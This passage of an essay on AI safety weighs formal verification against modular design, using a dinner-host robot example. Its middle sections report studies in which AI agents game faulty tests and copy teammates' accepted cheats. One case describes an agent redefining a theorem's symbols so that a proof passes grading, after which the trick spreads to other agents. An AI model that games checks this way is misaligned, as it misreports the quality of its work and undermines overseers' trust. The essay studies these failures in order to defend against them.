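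Claude's proofs are quite narrow. They cover 239 entry points into the libraries and assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a particular type of chip. A library that unpacked a photograph into the wrong image could still satisfy the theorem, as long as it didn't crash.

Another project shows what can go wrong outside such limits. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean, another proof checker. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs then found no memory errors in the program itself, but did find two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover. This is an excellent result for the proved part, and it shows why it is important to check which parts a proof covers.

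### Why "cook safely" has no proof

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the basic point that you can't verify a property until you have a property to verify. Wayne teaches TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. Its statements use ideas such as "always", meaning now and at every later moment, and "eventually", meaning now or at some later moment. A designer could use them to write rules for the dinner host:

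| Rule | What a proof would take for granted |
|---|---|
| Always: if a hand is within 20 cm of the knife, the knife is still | The camera recognises every hand, including one in an oven glove |
| Always: no fish leaves the pan until its centre reaches 63°C | The probe is in the thickest part of the fish |
| Always: the hob is off when nobody is awake in the flat | The host can tell dozing from reading |
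| Eventually: dinner is on the table | These guests can eat it |

The last rule is necessary because a host that never starts cooking obeys the other three. All four are exact enough to prove that the host's software follows them, but the proof would depend on what the camera detects. If the camera misses a hand, the software can follow the rule and still cut somebody. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists how well the mathematical model matches the real system among the factors that determine the quality of such evidence.

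The rules also leave out most of what people mean by cooking safely. They don't cover walnuts, a tea towel beside the flame, or a three-year-old reaching for the pan. The designer can add these, but the list will always be incomplete. A rule such as "nobody comes to harm" leaves nothing out, but it doesn't define anything a program could compute from its sensors. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules are both complete and exact.

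Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automatic tools detect. The problem is worse in cooking for guests, where nearly all the rules are implicit.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that, now that AI has made proofs easy to produce, the hard part is specifying the property and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the kitchen example supports their claim. Someone designing a mind from modules can therefore get mathematical guarantees mainly for the parts that were already easiest to define.

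A guarantee for one part doesn't extend to the machine that contains it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that builds robots around another firm's AI. RobotCorp can use that firm's safety case, but it must still justify the safety of its own robot. If it has doubts about the AI, it can add protections elsewhere in the robot, which is one practical advantage of modular design.

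### Cheating in company

Parts that pass their own tests can also behave differently together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to write code just to get past the tests. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

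Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, which a developer who tested only one agent might consider tolerable, at least one would cheat about 69% of the time, and the others would then see its success. The real chances aren't independent, since cheating is more likely on some problems than others, but a large team clearly doesn't need many cheaters for the other agents to see cheating succeed.

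Adding an AI reviewer to catch cheats helped less than its accuracy would suggest. In one experiment the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that the word "accepted" works as permission and that the cheat shows other agents how to pass. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

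The amount of information passed between agents made a large difference to how often they cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The narrow interface seems to have limited the spread of cheating, though such an interface can also lose information the next module needs. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

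The results also varied by model. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an exploit that nobody planted. The agents were proving theorems in Lean, and one discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. A bad specification let the proof pass the grading software, and the platform put it in a shared library, which spread the trick to other agents. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

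Agents' influence on one another is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board, and notes that those that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's design avoids this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

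These results count more against a patchwork of general agents than against Drexler's bounded services. Every agent in Vaid's teams could read a teammate's code and see how to use the idea in it, which a chess engine or a salt dispenser could not do. General agents can pick up each other's faults through the same ability that lets them work together without much planning.

### Would anybody buy it?

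One company might build a dinner host from bounded modules and have it stop to ask whenever something falls outside their jobs. Another might sell a single trained agent that carries on without asking. Most customers would probably buy the second, at least until it caused a fire.

Critics of Drexler and Conjecture expect this kind of pressure to defeat any modular design. Information gets lost between modules, whereas a unified agent can use all of it. People also want things that no bounded service provides, such as an agent that earns them money by whatever means it finds, without further supervision. And developers have often given up a design they could understand for one that worked better. When a critic raised this last point, Conjecture answered that choosing the less understandable design is a political decision, so governments would have to prevent it. That may be right, but it implies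 that engineering alone won't lead developers to choose modular designs.

Tomašev and colleagues reply that the most powerful general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Say a company handles 1,000 requests a day, and the best model costs 20 cents per request. Using it for everything costs $200 a day. If a specialist model that costs 1 cent per request can handle 900 of them, the daily bill falls to $29. Tomašev and colleagues add that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper.

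This is a good argument that future systems will have many parts, but a weak one that they will be safer. The market in this example rewards cheap parts, so a company could save its $171 a day without anyone understanding the system any better. A small trained network still consists of numbers that nobody can interpret, and something has to decide which 900 requests are routine.

Safety needs parts with exactly defined functions, and these may become much cheaper to verify if AI can write in weeks the proofs that used to take years. Keles expects engineers to build systems around verified parts, but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Waymo's cars already use a similar part, a separate layer that checks planned paths, though it lacks full proofs.

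Safety is therefore a good reason to design by hand the parts that limit what everything else can do, even when a trained system would perform better without them. Examples include the cutoff on the gripper, a cap on what an agent may spend, and a rule about what enters a shared record. These limits will sometimes interfere with the task, as when the cutoff makes the robot drop a heavy bishop. A company in a hurry may leave them out unless a regulator or an insurer requires them.

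That reason doesn't apply to building the host's understanding by hand. A handwritten module for predicting what a three-year-old will do next would be easy to inspect, but its predictions would be bad. The child would be better off with a trained model monitoring the pan and a simple valve that can turn off the gas regardless of the model's output.
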